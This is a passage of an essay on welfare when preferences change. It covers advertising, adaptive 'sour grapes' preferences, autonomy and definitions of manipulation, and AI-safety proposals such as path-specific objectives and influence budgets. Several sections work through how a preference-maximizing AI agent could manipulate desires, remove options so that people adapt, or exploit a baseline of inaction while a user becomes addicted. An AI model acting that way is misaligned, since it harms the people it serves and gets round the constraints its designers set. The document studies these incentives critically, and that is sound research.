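
dW = (p − c)dx − da = dπ − x dp.

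The firm advertises until a little more would add nothing to its profit, so dπ = 0. If advertising raises the price, dW is then negative, and the last bit of advertising does more harm than good. The term x dp is the extra money the customer pays the firm for units they would have bought anyway. The customer now values those units more, but this does not count as a gain, because by the new tastes the units would have been worth just as much without the advertising.

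Shapiro (1980), in a comment on *Advertising and Welfare*, showed that the argument fails when there is more than one consumer, because advertising can also change who buys. Suppose one fan values the only ticket to a concert at 8 and another values it at 6, so the first fan buys it. An advertisement then raises the second fan's valuation to 12, and the second fan buys it instead. The number of tickets sold is the same, but by the new tastes there is a gain of 4, which Dixit and Norman leave out. So even an analyst who accepts the new tastes needs to know whose valuations the advertising changed.

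### Changes that people approve at every step

Von Weizsäcker hopes to make it possible to measure policies by changing preferences by specifying how those preferences change. In his model, people's tastes depend on what they have been consuming, and adapt to any consumption that stays the same for long enough. His main condition is that if someone used to x prefers y, they will still prefer y to x once they are used to y. For example, a Berliner who would rather live in Paris will still prefer Paris once they are used to living there. He calls preferences that meet this condition "adaptive", but philosophers usually reserve that word for preferences formed in response to limited options. His other name for the condition, "preference conservatism", is clearer.

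The condition doesn't by itself rank driving against the tram, because drivers prefer driving and tram passengers prefer the tram. So he asks whether a person could get from one to the other through a series of changes, each of which they prefer at the time. Suppose commuters can also drive halfway and take the tram from there:

| Commuter is used to | Value of driving | Value of doing half and half | Value of the tram |
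|---|---|---|---|
| The tram | 3 | 9.2 | 9 |
| Half and half | 9.8 | 9.5 | 7 |
| Driving | 10 | 8 | 4 |

A tram passenger would refuse to go straight back to driving, but would agree to drive half the time and take the tram the other half. Once used to that, they would prefer to drive all the time. A driver doesn't prefer any of the alternatives to driving. Driving therefore ranks above the tram, even though tram passengers prefer the tram.

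This ranking makes sense only if a series of preferred changes can never lead back to where it started. Von Weizsäcker gives a short proof that assumes a common scale. Let U(x; y) be the value of x to someone used to y, and assume that people value each thing most when they are used to it. If someone moves from x₀ to x₁ and then to x₂, preferring each change at the time, then

U(x₀; x₀) < U(x₁; x₀) ≤ U(x₁; x₁) < U(x₂; x₁) ≤ U(x₂; x₂).

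Each < holds because the person prefers the change, and each ≤ holds because they then get used to it. For the tram passenger, the values are 9 < 9.2 ≤ 9.5 < 9.8 ≤ 10. The value the person places on what they have rises with every change, so they can never return to the start.

Without a common scale, conservatism isn't enough. Imagine three options, P, Q and R:

- Someone used to P ranks them Q, P, R.
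- Someone used to Q ranks them R, Q, P.
- Someone used to R ranks them P, R, Q.

Every pair satisfies the condition, yet this person would go from P to Q to R and back to P, preferring each change. To exclude such cases, von Weizsäcker assumes that options are bundles of goods in continuously variable amounts, that preferences vary smoothly, that more of every good is always better, and that preferences meet a technical regularity condition. Under these assumptions, he proves that people with conservative preferences never go in circles. In *Adaptive Preferences and Institutional Stability*, von Weizsäcker (2014) also states the converse, that circles are impossible only if preferences are conservative.

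If so, a single function can rank all bundles by whether preferred changes lead from one to another, and cost-benefit analysis can use this function much as it uses fixed tastes. The method doesn't work for people who tire of whatever they have. Von Weizsäcker notes in *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences* (2005) that someone could take them through a series of changes that each seem like an improvement but return them to where they started.

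The theory also needs the Improvement Axiom, which states that people prefer a series of such changes to staying where they are, even though they know their tastes will change along the way. This seems reasonable for food or housing, but less so for Voorhoeve's artist, who might welcome each small step towards becoming a banker and still dread the result.

A bigger limitation is that tastes in this model change only through consumption. The council's campaign changes them directly, and gets drivers onto the tram even though no series of changes they prefer would lead them there. A persuasive AI system could do the same. Von Weizsäcker welcomes "preference entrepreneurs", who introduce things that most people would reject at first but approve of later. But if preferences are conservative, later approval is poor evidence of improvement. Commuters would approve of the campaign afterwards, by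 7 to 3, even though it moved them down von Weizsäcker's own ranking.

### Deeper tastes that stay the same

Another approach is to deny that tastes really change. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) proposed that economists assume everyone has the same stable preferences. According to von Weizsäcker, they thought that attributing behaviour to a difference in tastes explains nothing. On this approach, someone who comes to love opera always wanted enjoyment and has become better at getting it from opera.

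The approach gives a single standard for judging the campaign, but it can be applied in more than one way. The campaign might make commuters enjoy the tram and spoil their pleasure in driving. Their stable desire for a pleasant journey then scores 10 without the campaign and 7 with it. Or the campaign might inform them accurately about their risk of a crash, and driving was only ever worth 3 to them. The score is then 3 without the campaign and 7 with it. In both cases commuters drive before the campaign and take the tram afterwards, so the analyst can't tell from their choices which case is true.

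The deeper preference might instead be an extended one, such as a preference for being someone who loves driving and drives over being someone who loves the tram and takes it. Harsanyi held that everyone ultimately has the same extended preferences. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, argue that even informed and rational people can differ in theirs. They add that a measure of well-being built from extended preferences will contradict what people want for their own lives, leave a huge number of comparisons undecided, or require odd assumptions about how preferences determine what is good. They discuss comparisons between different people, but a driver who comes to love the tram can also have different extended preferences before and after the change.

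### People who choose their own tastes

People sometimes change their tastes on purpose. *A Theory of Chosen Preferences* (Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues, 2021) presents a model in which people adopt worldviews that shape how they judge their experiences. When deciding whether to adopt a new worldview, they give weight λ to their current one and 1 − λ to the new one. The more weight they give the new one, the more flexible they are.

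For a driver who considers becoming a tram lover, the change is worth

(1 − λ) × 9 + λ × 4 = 9 − 5λ,

even before counting the cost. This is always less than 10, so no driver would choose the change, however flexible. For a tram lover who could return to loving driving at no cost, the change is worth

(1 − λ) × 10 + λ × 3 = 10 − 7λ.

This is more than 9 if λ is below one seventh, so only a very flexible tram lover would go back.

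Bernheim and colleagues prove that even people who wrongly expect to keep each new worldview forever can't cycle among worldviews, because they switch only if they will value their new choice, by their new standards, more than they value their present choice by their present ones. The proof is similar to von Weizsäcker's. But where people end up can depend on where they start. In one version of the model with two worldviews, people who begin on opposite sides of a threshold move to opposite extremes and stay there.

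In another version, one worldview rates every action higher than the other does. People with any flexibility eventually adopt the higher-rating worldview completely, some of them gradually. They choose to become easier to please, which is much the same change a maximizer would make in them.

The theory describes what people would choose and doesn't claim that they choose well. But it suggests that policy should change people's tastes only in ways they would choose themselves. That rule would rule out the tram campaign. It would offer less protection against a council, or an AI system, that could first make people more flexible.

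### What old and new tastes agree on

Bernheim and Rangel (2007), in *Toward Choice-Theoretic Foundations for Behavioral Welfare Economics*, extend welfare economics to people who make inconsistent choices. In their approach, one option is clearly better than another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. Applied to changing tastes, this becomes the rule of accepting only verdicts on which old and new tastes agree. The result is a partial ranking, which leaves some pairs of options unranked:

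| | By old tastes | By new tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Drive, no campaign | 10 | 3 |
| Tram, no campaign | 4 | 9 |
| Drive after the campaign | 8 | 1 |
| Tram after the campaign | 2 | 7 |

Taking the tram without a campaign is better by both sets of tastes than taking it after one, because the campaign costs money. A campaign that costs more than 6 is worse by both sets than doing nothing, since by the new tastes it leaves less than 9 − 6 = 3. If the campaign costs less than 6, the rule doesn't rank it against doing nothing.

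The rule can never approve a campaign that only changes tastes, as long as people already choose what is best by their old tastes. They could have done whatever they would do after the campaign without paying for the campaign, and they chose something else that was better by those tastes.

Effects on other people can change this. Suppose each driver causes other commuters delays worth 9. If everyone drives, each commuter gets 10 − 9 = 1 by the old tastes and 3 − 9 = −6 by the new ones. The campaign gives them 2 and 7, so it is better by both sets of tastes. A charge on driving that got everyone onto the tram would be better still, at 4 and 9, if the council could run it at no cost and returned the money. The rule therefore tends to rank changing prices above changing tastes.

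A council that does nothing when the rule doesn't determine what to do still shapes people's tastes. Commuters may love driving because earlier councils built roads instead of tram lines. If the council treats every disagreement as a reason not to act, it decides by the old tastes, which earlier policies helped to form.

*Mistakes or Reflexive Preferences* suggests filling some of the gaps by refining such rankings with evidence about people's higher-order preferences. If drivers already wish they liked the tram more, that is a reason to run the campaign. This is probably the best use of the agreement rule, but it works only if drivers had the wish before the campaign, since a good campaign could also produce the wish.

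### Standards outside people's tastes

An analyst can also fix the measure of welfare in advance. *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics* (2025) separates a welfare function U from the process by which people make decisions. It scores a policy by the discounted sum of U over time, given how people would behave under that policy. A policy can change what tempts people but not U, so its score doesn't rise just because it makes people value what they get.

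This works well when people agree about what counts as a mistake. If U represents a smoker's long-term interests, a policy that weakens cravings scores well to the extent that it leads the smoker to act on them. For the commuters, though, someone has to decide whether U ranks driving above the tram or the tram above driving, and the commuters' choices support both answers.

Ruan gives up preferences as the final measure. Ruan instead values a policy or an AI system by its lasting contribution to people's ability to flourish, compared with what would have happened without it. The theory covers health, relationships, agency and much else, and it sets minimum levels. Gains elsewhere can't make up for falling below them. If a companion chatbot's users lost the ability to decide things for themselves, making them want more of it would not count in its favor.

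Ruan deliberately gives no formula, arguing that people should make the value choices openly before anyone puts numbers on them. The council could judge its campaign by commuters' health, free time and independence, without asking whether a satisfied commuter should score 10 or 9. But it would first have to decide how to weigh an extra year of health against the pleasure of driving to work, and drivers and tram lovers may well disagree about that too.

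## Preferences adapted to a lack of options

The council's campaign changes commuters' tastes on purpose, but tastes can also change without a campaign, when people stop wanting what they can't have. In the fable, a fox sees grapes hanging out of reach, decides that they are sour, and no longer wants them. The social theorist Jon Elster called preferences formed in this way adaptive, and used them in the early 1980s to question utilitarianism. In the chapter *Sour grapes* (2016 edition), Elster asks why people's wants should settle a choice between options if the options on offer have already shaped those wants. A utilitarian would find no loss in keeping the fox from the grapes, since the fox thinks they are sour. But the fox thinks so only because he is convinced that he can't have them, so his preference is a poor reason for keeping them from him.

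Ruth wants to be an opera singer, but no training would give her the voice for it. Nadia wants to be a surgeon and would make a good one, but the medical schools in her country stop admitting women. In time both lose their ambitions and come to want, just as strongly, the teaching jobs they have. If all these desires have strength 9, both women's scores go from −9 to +9. Nadia's score shows no loss, because a career in surgery would also have scored +9.

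### How sour grapes works

On Elster's account, an adaptive preference comes from an unconscious process. It is painful to want something unattainable, and a drive to reduce that pain leads the person to downgrade it. The belief that the option is out of reach causes the change, but the person doesn't know this. Several other processes can look similar:

- **Character planning** is deliberate. Nadia might accept that the schools are closed and set out to cultivate a love of teaching.
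- **Learning** depends on what the option is like. If Nadia watches some operations and hates them, she will probably still not want to be a surgeon when the schools reopen.
- **Precommitment** runs in the opposite direction. Ulysses wanted to sail safely past the Sirens, so he had his crew tie him to the mast. He removed an option to protect a preference.
- **Manipulation** requires someone else who aims to change the preference. The fox's own mind does all the work.

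Elster has no objection to character planning, so he needs to distinguish it clearly from sour grapes. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, finds three suggestions in Elster's work for how to do this and rejects each as it stands. Elster calls sour grapes a purely causal process, but planning has causes too. He says it happens behind the person's back, but so does becoming hungry or sleepy, and neither threatens autonomy. He also says that drives shape adaptive preferences, whereas preferences about preferences guide planning. But sour grapes can produce those higher-order preferences as well. For example, a wife in a sexist society may want to have only obedient desires because an independent life isn't open to her.

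Colburn's test is instead whether the cause of a preference has to stay hidden from the person who has it. The fox can't sincerely say he dislikes the grapes because they are sour while knowing that he dislikes them because they are too high to reach, whereas Nadia the planner can say openly that she is learning to love teaching because the medical schools are closed.

### From the fox to deprivation

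The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum applied the idea to people who have adjusted to poverty or oppression. Both defend the capability approach, which assesses people's lives by what they are able to do and be, such as being well nourished. Ingrid Robeyns, in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, quotes Sen's remark that a hungry, ill and homeless person can still score highly on desire fulfilment after learning to take pleasure in "small mercies". Unlike the fox, which lost an ambition, someone who grows up with very little may never have wanted more.

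Sen's best-known evidence comes from India in 1944, after the Great Bengal Famine. *What are Adaptive Preferences?* (2015) reports that widows suffered more malnutrition and related illness than widowers, yet only 2.5% of widows described their health as ill or indifferent, compared with 48.5% of widowers. A government that allocated healthcare based on these answers would send most of it to widowers.

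The figures, though, record how people described their health, not what they wanted. A widow might call her health good by the standards she was used to and still want to be stronger. An agent that relies on her report would then miss that desire. If she really has stopped wanting better health, there is no such desire to satisfy, even for an agent that knows everything she wants. The survey is good evidence of low expectations, but we can't tell from it how many of the widows had also stopped wanting more.

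### What is wrong with an adapted preference

Philosophers have located the fault in four different places, and each answer treats Ruth and Nadia differently:

| Source of the fault | Ruth gives up opera | Nadia gives up surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of autonomy | Faulty if the cause has to stay hidden from her | Faulty if the cause has to stay hidden from her |
| Irrationality | Faulty if she now thinks opera is dull because she can't sing it | Faulty if she now thinks surgery is dull because she can't practise it |
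| Poor content | Not faulty | Probably not faulty |
| Unjust circumstances | Not faulty | Faulty |

Like Elster, Colburn thinks adaptive preferences undermine autonomy, which he takes to consist partly in deciding for oneself what is valuable. The fox hasn't decided this for himself, because something he can't be aware of explains his preference. But Nussbaum points out that most of us drop childhood dreams of being the world's best opera singer or basketball player, often without noticing why, and that this is usually a good thing. Ruth seems no worse off for dropping hers. Nadia, by contrast, could give up surgery through careful, fully conscious planning. Her preference for teaching would then be autonomous by Colburn's test, but the closed schools would still have kept her from the career she wanted.

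*The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* (2020) locates the fault in the person's reasoning. In its example, someone with a long commute cares more about a car's fuel efficiency than its interior. If the efficient car sells out, they have a reason to buy the other one but not to start caring more about interiors, because their commute is as long as ever. Similarly, the closed schools give Nadia a reason to become a teacher but no reason to think that surgery is dull. This is a convincing account of the fox's mistake. However, Ruth makes the same mistake if she decides that opera is dull, and Nadia avoids it if she keeps her high opinion of surgery and turns her attention to teaching.

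Some philosophers argue that many adapted preferences are fully rational and worth pursuing, and that the person's own appraisal can separate the good ones from the bad. On this view, if Nadia reflects on her wish to teach and endorses it, it is as good a guide for her as any other preference. This seems right as advice to Nadia, who has to live in the country as it is. It is less clear how much reflection the test should require. People can endorse inconsistent preferences even after thinking about them, but requiring full information would be too strict. The wife who wants to have only obedient desires would presumably endorse her obedience too, and her endorsement may have the same cause as the obedience.

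### Judging what people want

Nussbaum thinks Elster needs a theory of which things are worth having. In her view, a change of preference is a problem only if it leads people to want something they shouldn't. She discusses educational videos from SEWA, an organization of self-employed women in India. The videos made women more aware of their options, but nobody would call them progress if they had taught women to hide indoors all day. Nussbaum argues that we approve of the new preferences because we already think self-respect and economic independence are good.

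The philosopher Serene Khader defines adaptive preferences by both their content and their history. On her definition, an adaptive preference is inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, arose in conditions that don't support flourishing, and probably wouldn't have arisen in better ones. This covers someone who has come to accept severe hunger, but not Nadia, because teaching is consistent with basic flourishing. More generally, a definition restricted to preferences for bad lives leaves out people who have lost a good option and settled for another good one.

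Nussbaum's approach also risks being circular. She hopes that people from many cultures will agree on a list of central capabilities, but if only people who value the items on the list have reliable preferences, nobody can reliably reject an item. Elizabeth Barnes presses this objection on behalf of disabled people, many of whom say their lives go well and they don't wish they weren't disabled. These statements look like sour grapes to a theorist who assumes that disability makes life worse. But that assumption is what's in dispute, so the theorist needs independent evidence before dismissing them. Barnes compares disability to sex or sexuality, which can make someone's life harder without making their attachment to it suspect.

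According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Well-Being* (2026), Nussbaum once listed the use of all five senses as a capability that a flourishing life requires, which implied that blind and deaf people couldn't flourish. She now lists the ability to use whichever senses a person has. The change meets part of Barnes's objection, but it also shows how easily someone writing such a list can judge other people's desires by their own assumptions.

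Khader warns about similar mistakes in work with poor communities. An outsider may blame a woman's psychology when the problem is her lack of options, misread a trade-off, or fail to recognize an unfamiliar way of living well. One of Sen's widows who gave her food to her children might have cared more about their health than her own, or might have expected them to support her later. Either would be a sensible response to a terrible situation. Khader therefore recommends that development workers who suspect adaptation begin by talking with the people concerned and look for a strategy for change with them. This respects people's agency more than overriding them does, though an influential outsider could also use such conversations to produce agreement.

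### Unjust circumstances

*What are Adaptive Preferences?* argues that such a widow's preference might be a good guide to her own interests and still a bad guide to public policy. Her willingness to go hungry is no reason to give widows less healthcare, even if it is rational. The article proposes that a preference shouldn't help decide what people are entitled to if the person formed it without the central capabilities. Under this test, the preference of a monk who chose poverty from among several good options counts, but not that of a woman who wants the same few comforts and never had the chance to earn her own living. The test doesn't imply that she is irrational, and her preference could count even if she didn't value economic independence, so long as she had had the chance to try it.

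This is the only one of the four answers that distinguishes Ruth from Nadia the way most people would. It is also the least useful to a preference utilitarian, because it relies on a view of what people are entitled to whether or not they want it. According to the article, the two roles are the same for anyone who thinks that interests directly determine entitlements. If preference satisfaction determines Nadia's interests, and her interests determine what she is owed, then nobody owes her a place at medical school once she is a contented teacher.

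Dorsey (2018), in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring*, leaves open whether the usual examples are troubling, but argues that if they are, adaptation can't be the reason. The cases of Ruth and Nadia support this conclusion. Both adapted, but only Nadia's case is disturbing. The schools wronged her by excluding her, and they would have wronged her just as much if she had never adapted and had spent her life longing to operate.

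But adaptation does explain why a satisfaction score doesn't reflect the wrong done to Nadia. If she had kept wanting to be a surgeon, her score would have stayed at −9, and an agent trying to raise it would have had a reason to reopen the schools. Because she adapted, the agent no longer has that reason.

### How completely people adapt

Richard Lucas and others found that people's happiness is fairly stable but can also change by a large amount and stay changed. Psychologists had earlier thought that people adapt to almost anything. *Reactions to macro-level shocks and re-examination of adaptation theory using Big Data* describes the theory of the "hedonic treadmill", which holds that everyone has a set level of happiness and returns to it after good or bad events. David Lykken and Auke Tellegen concluded from this theory that adaptation is quick, complete and inevitable. Most of the evidence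 for adaptation came from studies of a single kind of event that compared different people at one time, which is a weak way to measure how far anyone has recovered.

Studies that follow the same people over time can give better evidence. Kohler and Vanhoutte (2025), in *Temporary Setback or Lasting Challenge?*, used five waves of a European survey to follow more than 3,500 people in later life as they went from having no difficulty with basic daily activities to having difficulty with at least one. Three measures of well-being, including life satisfaction, worsened substantially when the difficulty began. So people don't adapt to disability immediately, though the initial fall doesn't rule out substantial recovery later.

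In the longer run, people seem to adapt considerably, but not completely, to disability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 2023 review by Avram Hiller, who found that in most studies disabled people rate their well-being somewhat lower than other people do, and much lower with certain disabilities. Hiller doubts that prejudice and poor provision explain the whole gap. But he also found strong evidence that most disabled people lead good lives, and they rate their quality of life far higher than non-disabled people expect.

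These ratings don't show how much of the recovery comes from changed desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that newly disabled people learn new skills, change their goals, compare themselves with different people, and get used to unpleasant experiences. Of these, only the change of goals resembles what happens to the fox. A man who learns to get around his city in a wheelchair may be satisfying a desire he had all along. On a desire theory, someone who replaces an old goal with an easier one becomes better off, just as Ruth and Nadia do.

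On poverty, LibreTexts describes Tania Burchardt's analysis of a survey that has followed people born in Britain in 1970. Their aspirations varied with their social and economic background. Among sixteen-year-olds who could have stayed in full-time education, past deprivation strongly influenced whether they chose to. Adaptation would produce this pattern, but a teenager from a poor family may also leave school because the family needs money, or because they doubt that a qualification will get them a job. David Clark reviewed the evidence in development studies and found only limited support for the claim that poor people adapt. He also thought this evidence was hard to interpret. Many deprived people evidently still want more than they have.

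### Raising the score by removing options

Partial adaptation can be enough to give a maximizer a reason to remove options. Suppose 100 students, Nadia among them, each want to be a surgeon with strength 10. An agent has 400 units to spend on training, which costs 10 units for a surgeon and 4 for a teacher. If it trains 40 surgeons, the other 60 keep hoping and reapply every year, so the total is 400 − 600 = −200. If it closes the medical school and trains all 100 as teachers, some share q of them give up on surgery and come to want teaching with strength 8. The rest go on wanting to be surgeons. The total is then

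100 × (8q − 10(1 − q)) = 1,800q − 1,000.

| Share who adapt | School open | School closed |
|---|---|---|
| None | −200 | −1,000 |
| 50% | −200 | −100 |
| 90% | −200 | 620 |

Closing the school is better whenever more than about 44% of the students adapt. The agent could do this while obeying a strict ban on directly altering desires, because the students' desires change in response to the closure, without the agent arguing with anyone, drugging anyone or editing anyone's mind. It might not even have to close the school if it could convince the students that they had no chance of getting in.

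Richard Holton notes in a preface to Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) that if people adapt without limit, whatever we do will satisfy them. Satisfying preferences then gives no basis for choosing between options, and an agent that also cares about cost would give people whatever is cheapest.

Designers could rule out closing the school by widening the ban to cover indirect effects, as Carroll and colleagues' definition of influence does. But suppose the school shut its doors to women generations ago, and 100 women are now contented teachers who score 8 each, or 800 in total. If the agent opens 40 places and all 100 come to want one, the total falls to −200, so a maximizer will keep the school closed. The wider ban wouldn't help these women, because it would also forbid opening the school, which would change what they want.

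## Conditions on how a preference was formed: autonomy and freedom from manipulation

The contented teachers' scores seem misleading because of how the women came to want teaching. An agent could therefore refuse to count any desire that was formed in a bad way. Each of the 100 students who adapts to the closure would then add 0 instead of 8. But the agent still gains when a student stops longing to be a surgeon, because each such longing scores −10. If a share q of the students adapt, closing the school now scores −1,000(1 − q). With 90% adapting, that is −100, which is still better than the −200 from keeping the school open.

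The rule therefore has to cover the desires people lose as well as those they gain. If the agent keeps counting every ambition the closure ended, closing the school scores −1,000 however many students adapt, and the incentive disappears. But a student who stops wanting to be a surgeon after watching an operation shouldn't count as frustrated for life. The agent needs a test to distinguish these two ways of losing a desire. Philosophers have mostly looked for one in theories of autonomy, or self-government, which try to explain when a person's motives are really their own.

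### Approving of one's own desires

Harry Frankfurt proposed that people govern themselves when the desire that moves them is one they want to be moved by. Suppose two people can't resist the drug they are addicted to, but one hates the addiction and the other has no objection to it. On Frankfurt's view, only the second takes the drug autonomously. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002), theories of this kind don't require the higher-order desire to have any particular origin, or to be rational or well informed.

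This test excludes the morning desire of Parfit's addict, who regrets having it. As Parfit saw, it also excludes the desire to be out of pain. It excludes some harmless desires too. A man embarrassed by his love of sentimental films may still enjoy them very much, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) notes that people don't fully approve of many traits that are authentically theirs.

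Hypnosis is a harder case because a hypnotist who makes a woman want *The Song of Roland* can also make her approve of wanting it. We could ask whether she approves of that approval, but the hypnotist can arrange that too, and so on without end. Frankfurt tried to stop this regress by appealing first to a person's "decisive commitments" and later to their satisfaction with their motives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy* describes this satisfaction as an absence of "restlessness or resistance", but a competent hypnotist would remove those feelings too.

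### An acceptable history

John Christman and Alfred Mele instead look at how the person came to have the desire. Approval counts only if the person could reflect properly when forming it. Christman (2020), in *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, describes the condition as a demanding one, which rules out approval given in circumstances that effectively prevent reflection. The two tests often disagree:

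| Source of the desire | Does the person approve of it? | Does it have an acceptable history? |
|---|---|---|
| Hypnosis | Yes, if the hypnotist implants approval too | No, if she had no chance to reflect |
| Upbringing | Yes, if the adult is glad of it | Yes, if the child grew up able to question it |
| Schooling | Yes, if the former pupil is glad of it | Yes, if pupils learned to question their lessons |
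| Advertising | No, if the viewer wishes the craving away | Probably, if the viewer could think about the advert |
| Therapy | Yes, if the patient is glad of the change | Unclear if a drug produced it |

The history test handles the hypnotized woman better, but the method of influence can't be all that matters. A smoker who pays a hypnotist to remove a craving for cigarettes undergoes much the same process, and most people would count the smoker's new indifference to cigarettes as the smoker's own. The obvious difference is that the smoker asked for the change. Antidepressants can also change what people care about without giving them any reasons, and a severely depressed patient may be unable to reflect on the change beforehand. Yet it would be strange to ignore everything the patient wants after recovering.

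Permission can't be the only test either, because small children don't give any. They can't reflect on their first values while acquiring them, since reflection has to start from some values. A historical theory can instead base the test on what their upbringing left them able to do. People can later govern themselves if their education develops their ability to question their own attitudes, but are governed by their teachers if it takes that ability away. This test is a sensible way to distinguish education from indoctrination, but an agent could pass it by giving people desires that they are able to question but almost never will.

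The theory also risks being circular. Some influences on a person's thinking, such as a good argument, are compatible with autonomy, and others, such as brainwashing, are not. It is very hard to distinguish the two kinds without saying that the second stops people from thinking for themselves, and thinking for oneself is what the theory was supposed to explain. Some philosophers add the condition that nobody else may severely restrict a person's options while they form their desires. Nadia's wish to teach would fail this condition, but so might the wishes of a nun who freely chose a life of obedience.

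Rosati's point that hypnosis changes a woman to suit a good, instead of finding a good that suits her, gives a different reason to care about how a preference was formed. This is an objection only if the good fails to suit something about her other than the new desire. An adult with a settled character has many features that a good could suit or fail to suit. A musical child may have some too, in which case piano lessons reveal a good that already suited the child. A newborn has very few, and what its parents do will partly determine what suits it later. An agent that applied Rosati's idea would need a description of what each person is like as well as a list of what they want.

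### Defining manipulation

A more modest filter would exclude only desires that result from manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives the example of Irving, who fails to persuade Tonya with reasons, so he charms her, nags her, makes her feel guilty or gets her to doubt her own judgement. A good definition of manipulation should cover most of these tactics and leave out harmless forms of influence.

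One proposed definition of manipulation is influence that bypasses reason. This fits hypnosis, and it would fit subliminal advertising if that worked as well as people imagine. But none of Irving's tactics bypasses Tonya's reason completely. A politician may use biblical phrases in speeches so that religious voters will think he is one of them, but this doesn't bypass their reason either, because it depends on them drawing an inference. If we loosen the definition to include any influence that isn't rational, it also covers dressing up for a job interview and graphic warnings about smoking.

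Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. This definition fits recommender systems, whose users rarely know why they see one video and not another. However, it excludes open pressure, such as a teenager nagging for a new phone. A company's app could also fall outside the definition if the company announced that the app adapts to keep people watching, even if the app still affected them in the same way.

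Joel Rudinow defines manipulation as any attempt to influence someone by deceiving them or by playing on a supposed weakness, so his definition covers nagging. It doesn't explain what these two methods have in common or what counts as a weakness. A child's strong desire for praise is a weakness if a bully exploits it, but teachers also rely on that desire every day.

Michael Klenk's definition of manipulation is probably the most useful for machines, because it requires neither secrecy nor ill will. For Klenk, manipulators disregard whether their method reveals reasons to the person they influence. A recommender scored on clicks fits this description well. It might show someone an accurate documentary, but it would have shown a hoax if the hoax had scored better. Likewise, a maximizer of satisfied preferences will use a good argument only where a trick wouldn't produce more satisfaction.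 To prevent such manipulation, designers would have to reward the maximizer for revealing reasons, and then someone would have to judge which reasons are good.

Shlomo Cohen doubts that any definition of manipulation will work. He thinks influence can be more or less manipulative, depending on how far it has features such as exploiting vulnerabilities or lacking transparency. He may well be right about the word, but degrees of manipulation make a filter harder to build. Suppose an agent gives full weight to unmanipulated desires and half weight to slightly manipulated ones. It will then prefer creating and satisfying three slightly manipulated desires to satisfying one unmanipulated desire of the same strength.

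### Comparing with a baseline

Computer scientists have mostly tried to avoid defining manipulation. The simplest alternative is to compare people's preferences with a baseline. Carroll and colleagues used random recommendations as the baseline in their experiment with "safe" shifts, and later used inaction. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, favor penalizing the wrong kind of shift but think that random content is a poor guide to which shifts are wrong.

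The designer has to choose the baseline, and no choice suits every case. If the baseline is having no teacher, every successful lesson counts as a departure from it, so *Constructive Alignment* suggests comparing an AI tutor with a human one. It also accepts that doing nothing is a bad baseline for someone already heading towards addiction or violence, because intervening may be the way to preserve that person's agency.

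A baseline also measures only how much a person has changed from what he would have been. A system that turns a shy man into a keen gardener may change him as much as one that turns him into a compulsive gambler. An optimizer could also exploit the definition of inaction. If saying nothing counts as doing nothing, an assistant can stay silent while a user talks himself into gambling, and score well once he is addicted.

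### Ignoring gains that pass through the person

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, let an agent affect people's preferences but stop it from profiting by doing so. They call a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it. A person's political beliefs are an example. Their method has five steps:

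1. Designers decide which parts of the world are delicate.
2. They choose a default action.
3. A causal model predicts how the delicate parts would develop after the default action.
4. For each action the agent could take, the model works out the effects on everything else, while keeping the delicate parts on their default course.
5. The agent takes the action with the highest reward in this partly imaginary world.

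Suppose an app can show a user either news or gossip for two weeks. At first the user rates a week of news at 6 and a week of gossip at 4. A week of gossip changes these ratings to 2 for news and 10 for gossip.

| App shows | Actual ratings | Ratings if the default is news | Ratings if the default is gossip |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 6 + 6 = 12 | 6 + 6 = 12 | 6 + 2 = 8 |
| Gossip | 4 + 10 = 14 | 4 + 4 = 8 | 4 + 10 = 14 |

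An ordinary maximizer shows gossip because the user comes to love it. If the default is news, the new method ignores that change in preference and shows news. But if the designers make gossip the default, perhaps because the app already shows it, the method shows gossip too, so whoever sets the default can decide the result.

The method also permits side effects. If gossip is cheaper to stream and saves the company 3 a week, it scores 8 + 6 = 14 even with news as the default. The app then shows gossip and the user becomes a gossip fan, although that change itself added nothing to the score. Farquhar and colleagues therefore require the delicate parts to be "stable", meaning that influence not aimed at them is unlikely to do harm. They compare this to a puzzle box that opens if someone presses the right spots but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly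 stable because people hear from many sides and can think critically. This argument is weaker for someone who gets most of their news from one assistant, and nobody yet knows how to prove that a system is stable.

The method also relies on effects that experiments generally can't reveal beyond a single step, so the designers have to trust their causal model. And the agent can still benefit from changing anything they forgot to mark as delicate. If they mark a user's political beliefs but not the user's friendships, the agent has an incentive to change who the user's friends are.

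### Limits on the size and speed of influence

The caps in *Constructive Alignment* apply to side effects as well. Let θₜ be a person's preferences at step t, π the system's policy and π₀ the baseline policy. The gap between them is

Δ(t) = d(average θₜ under π, average θₜ under π₀),

where d is some measure of distance. The system must keep the sum of the gaps over all steps at or below a budget B, and each gap at or below a limit δ_max.

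Suppose a pupil's interest in books would stay at 5 on a ten-point scale under the baseline, δ_max is 3 and B is 12. A tutor permanently raises the interest to 8. The gap is 3 at every step, so the budget runs out after four steps, even if the tutor does nothing more. Over a long enough period, any lasting change, however small, will exceed any fixed budget. The rule therefore restricts lasting influence the most, although most teachers hope to have that kind of influence. A human-tutor baseline would help, because the pupil would be expected to gain some interest under it.

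The paper presents δ_max as a limit on speed, but the formula caps how far the pupil is from the baseline at each step, so it would allow a jump from 5 to 8 in one step. Limiting speed would require comparing each gap with the one before it.

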